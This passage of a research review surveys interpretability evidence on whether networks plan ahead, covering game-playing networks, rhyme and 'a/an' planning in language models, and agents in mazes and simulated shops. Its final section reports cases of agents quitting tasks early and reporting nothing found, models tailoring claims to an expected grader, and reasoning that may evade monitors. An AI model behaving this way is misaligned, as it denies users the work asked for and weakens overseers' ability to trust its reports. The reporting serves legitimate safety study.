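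Replies to their post offered two reasons why a transformer might look like this even if it had learned the game well. The first is that it can't update the board one move at a time. Only later layers can use a layer's result, so each move would need its own layer, and Othello-GPT has eight layers for a game that can last 60 moves. Partial rules that later layers correct may be close to the best this architecture can do.

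The other reply was that parallel computation can hide an algorithm. An ordinary program for checking legal moves also uses a short piece of code to run a long series of local checks. If those checks all ran at once, they might look like unrelated rules. Researchers could test for this by seeing whether the rules for one part of the board are shifted or rotated copies of the rules for another. If a short description generated most of the rules, "bag of heuristics" would be a misleading name.

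The two accounts are compatible, because the network can build its representation of the board from many local rules and still use that representation. Whether it has a world model then depends partly on how much one expects a world model to do.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) expect a model's knowledge of the board to help it with new tasks. They trained their own models on Othello, then gave them small sets of games labelled 0 or 1. The labels were random, except that games ending in the same board always had the same label. A model that relied on the board should give the same label to two new games that reach the same board by different moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their Othello-trained transformer scored 0.70, almost exactly the same as one that had never trained on Othello. It was worse than the untrained one at treating different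 boards differently, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.84.

The trained models tended to group boards that had the same legal moves. When the researchers retrained one to output the board itself, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. The models seem to have learned as much about the board as they needed for their original task.

This is consistent with the earlier interventions, because they tested whether the network uses the board to predict moves, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether it relies on the board when it learns something else. Their models may also have learned Othello less thoroughly than Li's, since their paper puts the share of top predictions that are legal at about 90 percent in one place and nearly 100 percent in another.

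Yuan and Søgaard (2025) take the more favourable view in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that a simple mapping could closely align the models' internal representations. They consider this much stronger evidence of a world model than the earlier probes. However, they compared the final layers, where any model that predicts legal moves should represent those moves. Some of the similarity could therefore come from the shared task rather than a shared representation of the board.

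The models were worse at producing two moves in a row than one. With the full set of random games, the error rate rose from below 0.1 percent for one move to between 3 and 6 percent for two. Earlier training on ordinary text often made performance worse, especially when the models were trained on few games.

### Do these networks plan alike?

A transformer trained on a simpler task is a useful comparison. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find paths through trees, diagrams that keep branching from a single starting point. It works backward from the goal. Jenner and colleagues cite it as a case where researchers could explain a network's reasoning in more detail than they could for Leela.

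Working backward suits this task because only one branch leads back toward the start at each level of the tree, so the network never has to choose between routes. Working forward would mean choosing among eight paths in a tree that forks in two at each of three levels.

| | Sokoban network | Leela | Othello-GPT | Tree transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The board | The board | A list of moves | A tree and a goal |
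| Training | Reward for solving levels | Matching the results of search | Predicting the next move in random games | Finding the path to the goal |
| What it represents | Routes for the boxes and the player | Some later moves in a line | The current board | Steps on the path |
| How this develops | Routes grow from both ends | Attention links later moves to the first | Local rules build up the board | The path grows backward from the goal |
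| Alternatives | Routes compete until one wins | Two lines can both affect the choice | No plans found to compare | Only one path exists |

The Sokoban network, Leela and the tree transformer all use information about later steps, but they don't share one planning algorithm. Some of their similarities are also weaker than they sound. Jenner and colleagues describe Leela's attention head as moving information "backward in time", from a future move to the present one. Any network that uses a future move to choose its present one has to do this somehow, so the description doesn't mean that Leela starts from checkmate and works backward.

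Where a network stores its plan probably depends on its architecture. Leela and the Sokoban network have separate activations for every square, and both store information about a move at a square involved in it. Othello-GPT instead has a token for each move, and researchers can read the whole board from its activations at the latest token. *Chessformer* (2026), which describes a newer transformer now built into Leela, reports that having one token per square lets researchers trace activations directly to the board.

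The Sokoban network extends its routes through its path channels one square at a time, while Leela links the third move directly to the first. This difference could come from the architecture, because attention can connect distant squares in one step. It could also come from the task, because a Sokoban box has to cross every square on its route, while a chess move can be described by its start and destination. Training a transformer on Sokoban would help separate the two explanations. If it still built routes square by square, the task would be the more likely cause.

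Vafa and colleagues trained five architectures, including recurrent networks and transformers, on the same Othello games. All five made poor use of the board on new tasks, so the weakness isn't peculiar to transformers. But the transformer did consistently worse than the others on a simpler task, which was to keep track of a position on a line after a series of steps left and right.

The lack of evidence for planning in Othello-GPT probably has more to do with its training data. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models trained on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a required arrangement. Models trained on random sequences of moves reached no goals on problems with more blocks than they had seen in training.

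Li and colleagues also trained a version of Othello-GPT on about 140,000 human games, in which most players were presumably trying to win. Its predictions depended on many squares that did not affect whether a move was legal, which suggests that it had learned something about strategy. Researchers could probe this version for the players' next few moves, then edit the representations the probes find, to test whether training on games played to win is enough to make the same architecture look ahead.

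## Do language models plan their words in advance?

Othello-GPT learned to predict the next move in random games and showed no sign of planning. Ordinary text gives a model more reason to look ahead, because a later word sometimes determines an earlier one. Someone about to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, and a poet who wants to end a line with "rabbit" has to write a line that leads to that word. Researchers have used both situations to test whether language models plan ahead.

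### Two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning has two conditions, which they call forward planning and backward planning. A model plans forward if its representation of a word causes it to produce that word later, beyond the very next token. It plans backward if the same representation also shapes the words leading up to that word.

Their example of forward planning alone is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation doesn't affect the words in between. In the "accountant" example, "an" does depend on the word after it.

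Both conditions concern causes, so reading a later word from the model's activations with a probe isn't enough to show planning, as the network that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 illustrates. Hanna and Ameisen criticize earlier studies for often treating a successful probe as evidence of planning. The Texas example shows that a network can also pass a causal test for the last word of a sentence and still fail the second condition.

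### The starving rabbit

The best-known evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

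To find out, they trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate parts of the model using 30 million features. Only a few of these features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular word. At the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" had activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit".

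The researchers then edited the original model to check that these features mattered:

- When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to end on "habit" instead, in lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit".
- When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem, the last word changed. The same edit had no effect at any other token in the prompt.
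- In a random sample of 25 poems, they added "rabbit" or "green" and the model ended its line with the added word 70 percent of the time.

The first result is also relevant to backward planning, because the middle of the line changed along with its end. The "rabbit" features made the word "like" more probable by activating features for comparisons. In another poem, which began with a silver moon, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", a line that leads naturally to its last word. The ending fit less naturally in a poem about a bot named Claude, which continued "who tried to be helpful and green".

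Having two candidate words active at once is one part of search, but the experiments don't show how the model chose between them. It's also unclear how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some features or because the model doesn't always plan. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. They rightly describe these examples as existence proofs.

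### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models, which are open models from Alibaba, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They prepared 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, 105 of which called for "an". Each description followed a completed example, such as a sentence ending "is a therapist", so that the model would continue in the same form.

A model can do well on this task without planning, because "a" is far more common than "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". The middle sizes did somewhat better, and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it. The smaller models sometimes failed even when they could work out what came next. In a similar task about dogs leaving a group, some could work out that one dog remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

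In the 14-billion-parameter model, the choice of "an" worked roughly like this:

1. The description of someone who handles financial records activates features for "accountant".
2. Those features activate others that promote the word "an".
3. The model writes "an", and the "accountant" features then help it to write "accountant".

To test this account, Hanna and Ameisen switched off the planning features, which made "an" less likely. They also multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had failed, which made "an" much more likely. Neither edit did much when the right answer was "a", presumably because a model needs no plan to choose its default. Boosting random features didn't help.

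The "accountant" features might have promoted "an" directly, because the two are associated. So the researchers repeated the edits while holding all the model's other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, and boosting now hurt as often as it helped. Much of the influence therefore passes through the features for "an", as the three steps require.

Boosting also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they seem to have an unreliable version of the same mechanism. When these models wrongly chose "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded. Anyone comparing models by behaviour alone would have concluded that these models could not plan.

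All this is good evidence of latent planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it. But the plan covers only one noun and the word before it, far less than fifty moves of Sokoban.

### Rhymes without much preparation

Writing a rhyming couplet requires planning further ahead, and the Qwen-3 models did little planning on this task. The largest model completed about 60 percent of couplets with an exact rhyme. For example, when the first line ended with "stayed", it completed the couplet with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

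Hanna and Ameisen found that the rhyme hardly influenced how the model began a second line like this. Partway through, features that respond to the approaching end of a line became active. These caused the model to attend back to the end of the first line and copy its rhyme features forward, and those features eventually promoted a rhyming word. This is closer to the improvisation that Lindsey's team had expected to find in Claude.

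The researchers also tested the two conditions separately. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. This is reasonable evidence that they plan ahead, given how often they rhyme at all.

To test for backward planning, they compared the second line that the model wrote under this edit with the one it wrote normally. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme, the line written under the edit should lead up to it better. They removed the last word from both lines and had the model, still under the edit, fill it in. The model was equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either line, so it had not prepared for that rhyme when it wrote the line under the edit.

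Some short phrases were exceptions. For example, the largest model sometimes had a feature for "night" active before it wrote "in the night". Adding such features while a model continued a children's story could make it write a whole suitable phrase, and larger models did this more often. But these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

By contrast, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reported planning in all 23 open models they tested, which came from four families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their method needs no transcoder. To push a couplet from rhymes with "sick" towards rhymes with "pain", they averaged a model's activations over many first lines of each kind and added the difference between the averages at a single token. In most of the models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the model rhymed without this change.

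To test for backward planning, they took a second line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deleted its last word, and asked the model to finish it without seeing the first line, which had ended in "brick". All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words already favoured it. Lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme in the same way.

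The results of the two studies may conflict less than their conclusions do. A line can pass Maar's test even if only its last two or three words prepare for the rhyme, and Hanna and Ameisen also found preparation over short phrases. Maar and colleagues count any improvement over chance, and they agree that the evidence is weaker in smaller models. When they steered each of 23 models towards a noun such as "eye" or "heart", the balance of "a" and "an" shifted every time, although Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models never got "an" right. Both results can hold, because a model's preferences can shift in the right direction long before it gives the right answer.

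Maar's method worked in every model when it steered at the last word of the first line, but the resulting change of rhyme is weak evidence of planning by itself. A model that improvises also uses that word to find its rhyme. If researchers steer it to treat "brick" as a word that rhymes with "pain", it will end its next line with "rain" even without a plan. The case for planning in the smaller models therefore depends on the test with the hidden first line.

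### Where models keep the rhyme

The line break is a better place to look for planning because it has no sound of its own. If changing the activations there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information to that token and used it later. *Where's the Plan?* compares 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at both positions.

The researchers first trained probes to predict a word eight tokens ahead. In ordinary text, these did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break, probes at the line break did far better. Their advantage over probes one token later grew with model size and was clear in the largest model of each family.

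They then used activation patching. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended with "a sudden sense of fright" in one version and "a sudden sense of fear" in the other. They ran the model on the "fright" version but inserted activations from the "fear" version at one token, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". One successful patch produced "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows the share of second lines that switched to the other version's rhyme when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer.

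| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma-3 model used the rhyme information at the line break. Researchers could also read this information from the other large models, but changing it made almost no difference, as with the Sokoban probe that could predict the next box. The information is probably there because the line break attends to the word before it and picks up the rhyme, whether or not the model uses it later.

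Patching one layer at a time showed that Gemma-3 27B has copied the rhyme from the last word to the line break by around layer 30. In the early layers, patching the last word was very effective at redirecting the rhyme, and patching the line break did nothing. Around layer 30 this reversed, and at layer 33 patching the line break redirected 63 percent of the rhymes.

Five attention heads do most of the copying. The researchers ranked the heads in the relevant layers by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word. The top three gave that word at least 95 percent of their attention, yet patching up to three heads had almost no effect. Patching the top five redirected 46 percent of the rhymes.

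That experiment replaced everything the five heads contributed at the line break, including anything they had picked up from other words. To isolate the route from the last word, the researchers used two runs:

1. They ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's activations taken from the "fear" prompt, and recorded what the five heads then sent to the line break.
2. They ran the "fright" prompt again, unchanged except that they inserted those recorded signals.

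This redirected 57 percent of the rhymes, about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing everything at the line break. Random sets of heads had no effect. The finding is unusually specific for such a large model, but it comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the true figure for the best layer could plausibly be between 48 and 78 percent.

Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break works in Gemma-3 27B, and in one other model, the older Gemma-2 9B. In Gemma-2 9B, two attention heads read from the last word of the first line and the line break while the model writes the second line. In four examples, these heads accounted for 59 to 93 percent of steering's effect on a word in the middle of the second line. An effect on a mid-line word is stronger evidence of backward planning than a change in the final rhyme, which is all that the patching experiments in *Where's the Plan?*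 measured.

Whether a model stores a rhyme at the line break doesn't determine whether it plans the next line. Gemma-3 27B might carry the sound "-ear" forward and still choose the rhyming word just before writing it. A Llama model might attend to "fright" from the third word of the next line and start preparing for "night" there. The storage location matters mainly because researchers who know it can edit the rhyme without also changing the model's representation of the first line.

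### The same edit with a different effect

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the line-break result from Claude in four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin's edit was similar to the one in Lindsey's experiment: it suppressed features for one rhyme and added a feature for another. The edit had a strong effect, but when Jacopin applied it to Gemma-2 2B with the smaller of two transcoders, the added word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 attempts. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "around" is the added word and the line keeps the poem's original rhyme.

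Jacopin may have tested the wrong features, because Jacopin chose them by which words they promote, whereas Lindsey's team traced theirs back from a finished line. So Jacopin also used plain patching on Gemma-2 2B, with pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. Replacing everything at the line break changed the rhyme of the fourth line in 11 of 1,260 attempts, compared with 4 without the patch. The difference could easily be chance. Jacopin interprets this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not a refutation of it.

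The results depended on the tools as well as the models. The largest effects Jacopin could produce with the same procedure varied by a factor of more than a million between transcoders. A researcher who had used only one transcoder could have correctly called its effect dramatic or negligible, depending on which one it was.

### A newer Claude model

The evidence closest to current frontier models comes from Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the rabbit experiment on this model. They trained one copy of it to turn an activation into a written description and another to turn the description back into an activation. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit.

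They edited this description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model at the line break. With a strong enough edit, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although neither rhymes with "grab it". The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

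The descriptions are not fully reliable. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, warns that they sometimes include invented details, and the one for this couplet quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. The edit is better evidence because it changed what the model wrote. But in the published example, it changed only "starving rabbit" to "ferocious mouse" in the line, so it barely tests backward planning. The couplet had also been public since March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training. A set of new couplets would be a much better test.

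A model can also represent words that it never writes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method that averages over a thousand prompts to find the words an activation tends to make a model say, now or later. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, they found "halfway" and "done" among these words, though the model wrote neither. Suppressing such representations left the model fluent but impaired its complex reasoning. These representations might well help a model plan, but they meet Hanna and Ameisen's first condition only if the model eventually writes the word.

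### From one language model to another

Only part of Lindsey's finding carried over to other language models. Several of them represent a later word and use it to choose an earlier one, so latent planning doesn't require anything peculiar to Claude. The line break's role was much less general. It reappeared in Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B but not in Gemma-3 12B, which lies between them in size, or in Llama-3.1 70B, which is more than twice as large as either, so a researcher could not have predicted where to make the edit from a model's size or family.

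Planning in one task is also weak evidence of planning in another, even within a single model. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma-2 9B contribute little when the model chooses "a" or "an" before an answer. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting where planning is common and most improves their predictions. Outside planning, however, they point to a circuit for two-step factual questions in Gemma-2 2B that resembles the one in the far larger Claude 3.5 Haiku.

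Most of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The open ones date from 2024 and 2025, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has forty times as many, although it uses only a small share of them at a time. Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger Qwen-3 models, so it is reasonable to expect more in frontier models. But the jump from 0 to 67 percent between two sizes of Gemma-3 suggests that planning may not increase smoothly with size.

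Training has changed too. In next-token training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" is then given the correct "an", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning, it continues from whatever it wrote. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this puts more pressure on a model to plan. If so, results from older models may underestimate how much current ones plan. None of these studies compared a model before and after heavy reinforcement learning. The nearest evidence is from Maar and colleagues, whose planning measures were generally higher in models further trained to follow instructions. Those models also rhymed better, so it's hard to tell whether they planned more or had just become better at rhyming.

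## What happens inside language models that act over many steps?

A language model has to plan only a few words ahead to end a line with "rabbit". An agent repairing a database may take hundreds of actions, but it doesn't have to keep the whole plan in its activations. It can write the plan down, or save it in a file and reread it later. Researchers who look for a plan in an agent's activations therefore also have to find out how much of the plan is there.

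### Where an agent keeps its plan

*From Features to Actions* (2026) describes agents as working through sequences of observations, reasoning steps and tool calls instead of making a single prediction. This gives an agent three places to keep a plan:

- **Activations.** The model computes these as it reads its prompt and writes each token, and later tokens can draw on them through attention.
- **Written reasoning.** The model reads back everything it writes. This gives it more time to compute, as thinking steps do for the Sokoban network, and also leaves a record.
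- **Memory and tools outside the model.** These include files, search results and any notes that the surrounding software adds to the prompt.

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues give an example from a simulated online shop. The agent had to find a dual-band media player with a quad-core processor for under $340. It ran a search, clicked on a $329 player and bought it. At every step, the software showed it the instructions, the current page and a list of its earlier actions, so the agent didn't need to remember what it had done. But the researchers had told it to reply with only an action, so any plan for what to do if the first player was unsuitable could only have been in its activations.

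A Sokoban network writes nothing down, so any plan it has must be in its activations. If an agent does write, a probe of its activations may find nothing even though the agent has a written plan. A successful probe may also be weaker evidence of internal planning than it seems, because the activations might only reflect a plan that is already in the text.

### An early search for plans in Blocksworld

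In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for plans in two language models, Llama-2 and Vicuna, each with about 7 billion parameters. The models had to rearrange stacks of coloured blocks to match a goal. The researchers trained both models on this task and simplified it to filling in one colour at a time. Even so, the models solved only 61 and 63 percent of the six-step problems with six blocks. The researchers analysed 400 problems that the models had solved.

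At the first step, a probe of Llama-2 predicted the answer to the sixth step with 51 percent accuracy, compared with about 17 percent for guessing among six colours. But the prompt stated the goal, and the last step of a solution usually puts a block in its goal position. The probe may therefore have detected the goal instead of a plan. The 51 percent figure is also the best result from several probes, tested on only about 80 problems.

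Men and colleagues then hid all the earlier steps from the model and made one of them visible again. In Vicuna, restoring only the second step raised the probability of the correct sixth answer by 0.24. The researchers took this as causal evidence that the model looks ahead. However, a model that never looked ahead would also need the earlier steps to work out where the blocks are now.

### A maze, before and after reasoning

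*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that writes out its reasoning before each move. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and it received each maze as text with every square visible. It made an optimal move 97 percent of the time in the smallest mazes (7×7 squares) and 79 percent of the time in the largest (15×15).

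The researchers read the model's activations at the end of the prompt and again after the reasoning. Before reasoning, a small nonlinear probe correctly identified about 75 percent of the squares as wall, open space, agent or goal. In the largest mazes, its best guess for the goal's location was off by less than two squares on average. After reasoning, its accuracy on the whole maze fell to 60 percent. A linear probe did much worse, with 39 percent accuracy on 11×11 mazes before reasoning.

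To look for plans, they trained a small transformer to predict the agent's next ten moves from the activations of three tokens. The transformer had to predict all ten at once, because if it had predicted them one by one, it could have used its first guesses to construct a plausible route by itself.

This decoder got the next move right 41.5 percent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 percent after, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four directions. It predicted sequences of five or more moves better before reasoning, when it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for random guesses. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the maze as a whole towards the next move.

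The result for longer sequences is weak. With about 300 routes in the test set, 7.3 percent is only about 20 routes. Random guessing is also too low a baseline, because an agent that has just moved right will often move right again. A decoder given only the general direction of the goal would do much better than chance.

By the end of its reasoning, the model has usually settled on its next move and gives it a probability close to 1, yet the decoder missed a third of these moves. Someone who read the reasoning might have predicted nearly all the moves, so a useful test would be whether the activations reveal anything that the text doesn't.

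Arghal and colleagues also compared the agent's mistakes with the maze that the probe had recovered. On average, 58 percent of the mistaken moves would have been optimal in that maze, which suggests that the agent was pursuing the goal using an imprecise internal map. But some matches would occur by chance, since one or two of the four moves are usually optimal in any maze. And at every maze size, the agent's moves fitted the real maze better than the recovered one. The agent could attend to the original maze in its prompt, so it didn't have to rely on the rough summary that the probe recovered.

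The study's causal evidence is mostly negative. The researchers patched in activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. None of the 456 single-layer patches changed the agent's move. Patching every layer at once could change it, but doing this at the tokens that describe the maze is almost the same as showing the model a different maze. The study therefore shows that some information about upcoming moves is present before the agent acts, but not that the agent uses it as a plan.

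The researchers had also planned to hide parts of the maze, but gave up because GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model from OpenAI, also returned to known dead ends. Both models had a full record of their earlier moves but made little use of it. Their written reasoning was almost entirely about the next step.

### Agents that choose the worse action

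Luo and colleagues hid most of the map, but their software kept a list of every square the agent had seen and included it in each prompt. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. On a 5×5 grid, the agent could see only the four squares next to it and had 24 moves to reach the goal. The smaller Qwen model succeeded on 13 percent of the maps and the other two on 55 and 58 percent. Many failures involved going back and forth between two squares, which the smaller Qwen model did at least once on 81 percent of the maps.

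The researchers wanted to know whether the agents failed to recognise the better move or recognised it and chose another. They trained linear probes to predict each action's value, meaning how good its consequences are likely to be. On the grid, they measured value by the length of the shortest remaining route to the goal, counting unseen squares as open. In the shop, no formula gives the value of clicking on a product, so they let the agent continue 40 times from each click and averaged the final scores, which measured how well each purchase matched the instructions.

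The probes read activations from the prompt, before the agent had written anything. The table compares the probe's choice with the agent's choice in the same situations.

| Setting and model | Agent chose the better action | Probe ranked it first | Probe right, agent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5 7B | 41.4% | 97.9% | 58.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.3% | 99.7% | 37.5% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5 32B | 64.2% | 98.2% | 34.2% |
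| Shop, Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7% | 84.3% | 43.9% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 55.2% | 82.3% | 39.8% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5 32B | 49.9% | 80.2% | 39.8% |

The reverse, where the agent was right and the probe wrong, happened in less than 2 percent of grid situations. Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation, where "policy" means how the agent chooses actions.

The shop agents did about as well as chance, partly because of which situations the researchers chose. The researchers compared the product an agent would normally click with others it sometimes clicked, so they were testing decisions where the agent's choice already varied. The results don't mean that an agent chooses wrongly in about half of all its clicks.

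In GPT-OSS-20B, the gap could also arise during reasoning, which the researchers had set to low effort. The probe read the activations before the model reasoned, and the model chose its action afterwards. The model might have started with the right ranking and then changed it while reasoning. This can't explain the results for the Qwen models, which have no separate reasoning mode and were told to answer immediately.

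### Does the probe work out the answer itself?

When a probe makes better choices than the model it reads, the probe may be computing part of the answer itself. Luo's probes learned from examples labelled with the correct values, while the agents had no such training on the grid. A model's activations might encode that the goal is above and that the square above is blocked, without the model combining the two facts. A probe could learn to combine them into a ranking.

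Two results make this less likely. First, a linear probe ranked the moves correctly when a known obstacle made a detour necessary, even though a linear probe only computes a weighted sum of activations and can't trace a route through a maze. In these cases, the researchers' simple baseline, which always picks the square the fewest rows and columns from the goal, gave the wrong answer. Second, another linear probe could estimate the distance to the goal from every open square on the grid, including squares where obstacles made the route longer. That would be hard to do by adding up separate facts about obstacles, because the effect of one obstacle depends on where the others are.

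However, a 5×5 grid limits the number of possible detours, and each activation consists of thousands of numbers, which gives a probe many partial combinations to use. The baselines were also weak for this purpose. The shop baseline ranked products by how many distinctive words they shared with the instructions, and unlike the probes, neither baseline learned from the correct answers.

A better comparison would train the same kind of probe directly on the list of squares in the prompt. Bush and colleagues did this in Sokoban and found that a probe trained on the network's activations did far better than one trained on the board. Until someone does the same for these agents, the safer conclusion is that their activations contain enough information for a simple probe to rank the actions. It is less certain that the models themselves rank them.

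### From reading a value to changing a choice

If the agents used the values that the probes found, editing those values should change what the agents do. Luo and colleagues first made the smallest edit that would change the probe's reading by a chosen amount, but this had little effect on the agents' preferences. Larger edits in the same direction worked in some layers, but not consistently across the two tasks.

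This can happen because a probe finds a direction along which values are easy to read, but the model's later layers may not use that direction. The smallest edit that changes the probe's reading may also leave everything else in the activations unchanged, including whatever the model uses to choose.

The researchers had more success with a method they call Natural Value Transport, which copies the way activations change when an action really becomes better or worse. On the grid, it works as follows:

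1. Prepare two prompts that are identical except that one newly seen square is blocked in the first and free in the second.
2. Record the difference in the model's activations, Δh, and the difference in the four values that the probe reads, Δv.
3. Repeat this for many pairs and find the matrix B that makes BΔv as close as possible to Δh.
4. To make the agent favour a different move, choose the desired change in values, δv, and add Bδv to its activations.

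In the shop, the researchers compared two products on the same page instead of two versions of a map. These edits shifted the agents' preferences more consistently, especially in later layers. Random edits of the same size did not, nor did edits made after scrambling the link between values and activations.

They then combined the two tools, using the probe to decide which action was better and the edit to push the agent towards it. The smaller Qwen model reached the goal on 30 of 100 new maps, up from 14. GPT-OSS-20B improved from 58 to 64 and the larger Qwen model from 59 to 68, gains small enough that chance may have contributed. On the grid, the software also replaced any move into a known obstacle with the best valid move, so some of the improvement may not come from the edits. In the shop, the larger Qwen model improved most, with its average score rising from 0.358 to 0.452 out of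 1.

These results show that the probe's rankings are good enough to improve an agent's decisions, but not that the agent normally uses such a ranking. In the first step of the method, the two prompts differ in an obstacle as well as in the value of a move, so the edit may make the model act as if the way were blocked rather than use a value it had previously ignored. Researchers could separate these explanations by changing a move's value without adding an obstacle near the agent, for example by moving the goal, and checking whether the same edit still worked.

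### Plans that settle as the text grows

An agent's prompt grows as the agent works, which may change how it plans. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) propose that models plan less firmly at the start of a response because text written by people differs from text written by models. As a model's own words accumulate, it should become more certain and keep to its plan for longer.

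In one experiment, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters wrote 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. The activations after each guess predicted the guess three steps later increasingly well as the sequence went on, with R² rising to nearly 0.8 in Llama and close to 1 in Qwen.

A simpler explanation is possible. The researchers had the models choose the most probable token every time, which often leads to repetition. If the numbers fell into a pattern, such as 0, 2, 4, 6, later ones would be easy to predict even if the model had no plan. Each model also had only 69 sequences, and each activation had more than 3,500 values, so a regression could fit the data closely without predicting new sequences well.

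A second experiment gives more direct evidence of false first steps. Yan and colleagues gave the models 64 random numbers from a bell curve and asked them to continue the list. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, but its later numbers moved towards 10. When Llama continued a list it had written itself, its first number averaged 9.4. For Qwen, the source of the list made no statistically significant difference to the first number.

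Neither model was acting as an agent, and an agent's prompt also fills up with text it didn't write, such as web pages and error messages. But the idea suggests checking whether a plan read at the first step is still there several steps later. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) gives another reason to check. It reports that agents use their deeper layers more and more as a task goes on, and that the pattern depends on the architecture. A probe trained on one layer at the start of a task may therefore become less reliable even if the plan hasn't changed.

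### Inside a frontier agent

Anthropic has published some evidence from inside its own, much larger models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model released in June, describes monitoring activations during most of the later stages of training. Probes flagged suspicious transcripts, and another Claude model investigated them by turning activations into written descriptions, the same method Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on the rabbit couplet.

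In two of the published cases, agents stopped work early. In one, the user asked the model to search a collection of papers exhaustively, but it made a single search, reported finding nothing relevant and stopped. The descriptions of its activations referred to running out of tokens, although it had 2.43 million left. In the other, the model was speeding up a piece of software during a very long session. At the points where it decided to wind down, the descriptions referred to tiredness and a growing risk of errors, neither of which appeared in its text.

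These cases suggest that an agent's activations can contain considerations that affect a decision but don't appear in its written reasoning. But Anthropic warns that the descriptions, which are sometimes invented, indicate only which concepts the model associates with its situation. The published account of these two cases reports no edit to test whether the model would have continued without the supposed worry. Even an accurate description would not be evidence of a plan, because a reason to stop is not a sequence of future actions.

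Anthropic did make such an edit when it studied how the model responds to being graded. Many activations from coding tasks in training suggested that the model expected a grader to assess its work, though its written output usually didn't mention this. When researchers suppressed this expectation, the model wrote less often that it had behaved well or followed instructions. It also earned less reward for its behaviour. This is causal evidence that an unwritten consideration can influence a frontier model over a long task, although the edit mostly affected style and the experiment used a somewhat different version of the model.

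Written reasoning may also become a less reliable guide to what agents are doing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that the model is among the best the company has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The company found no long-term strategic deception when it monitored its own internal use of the model.

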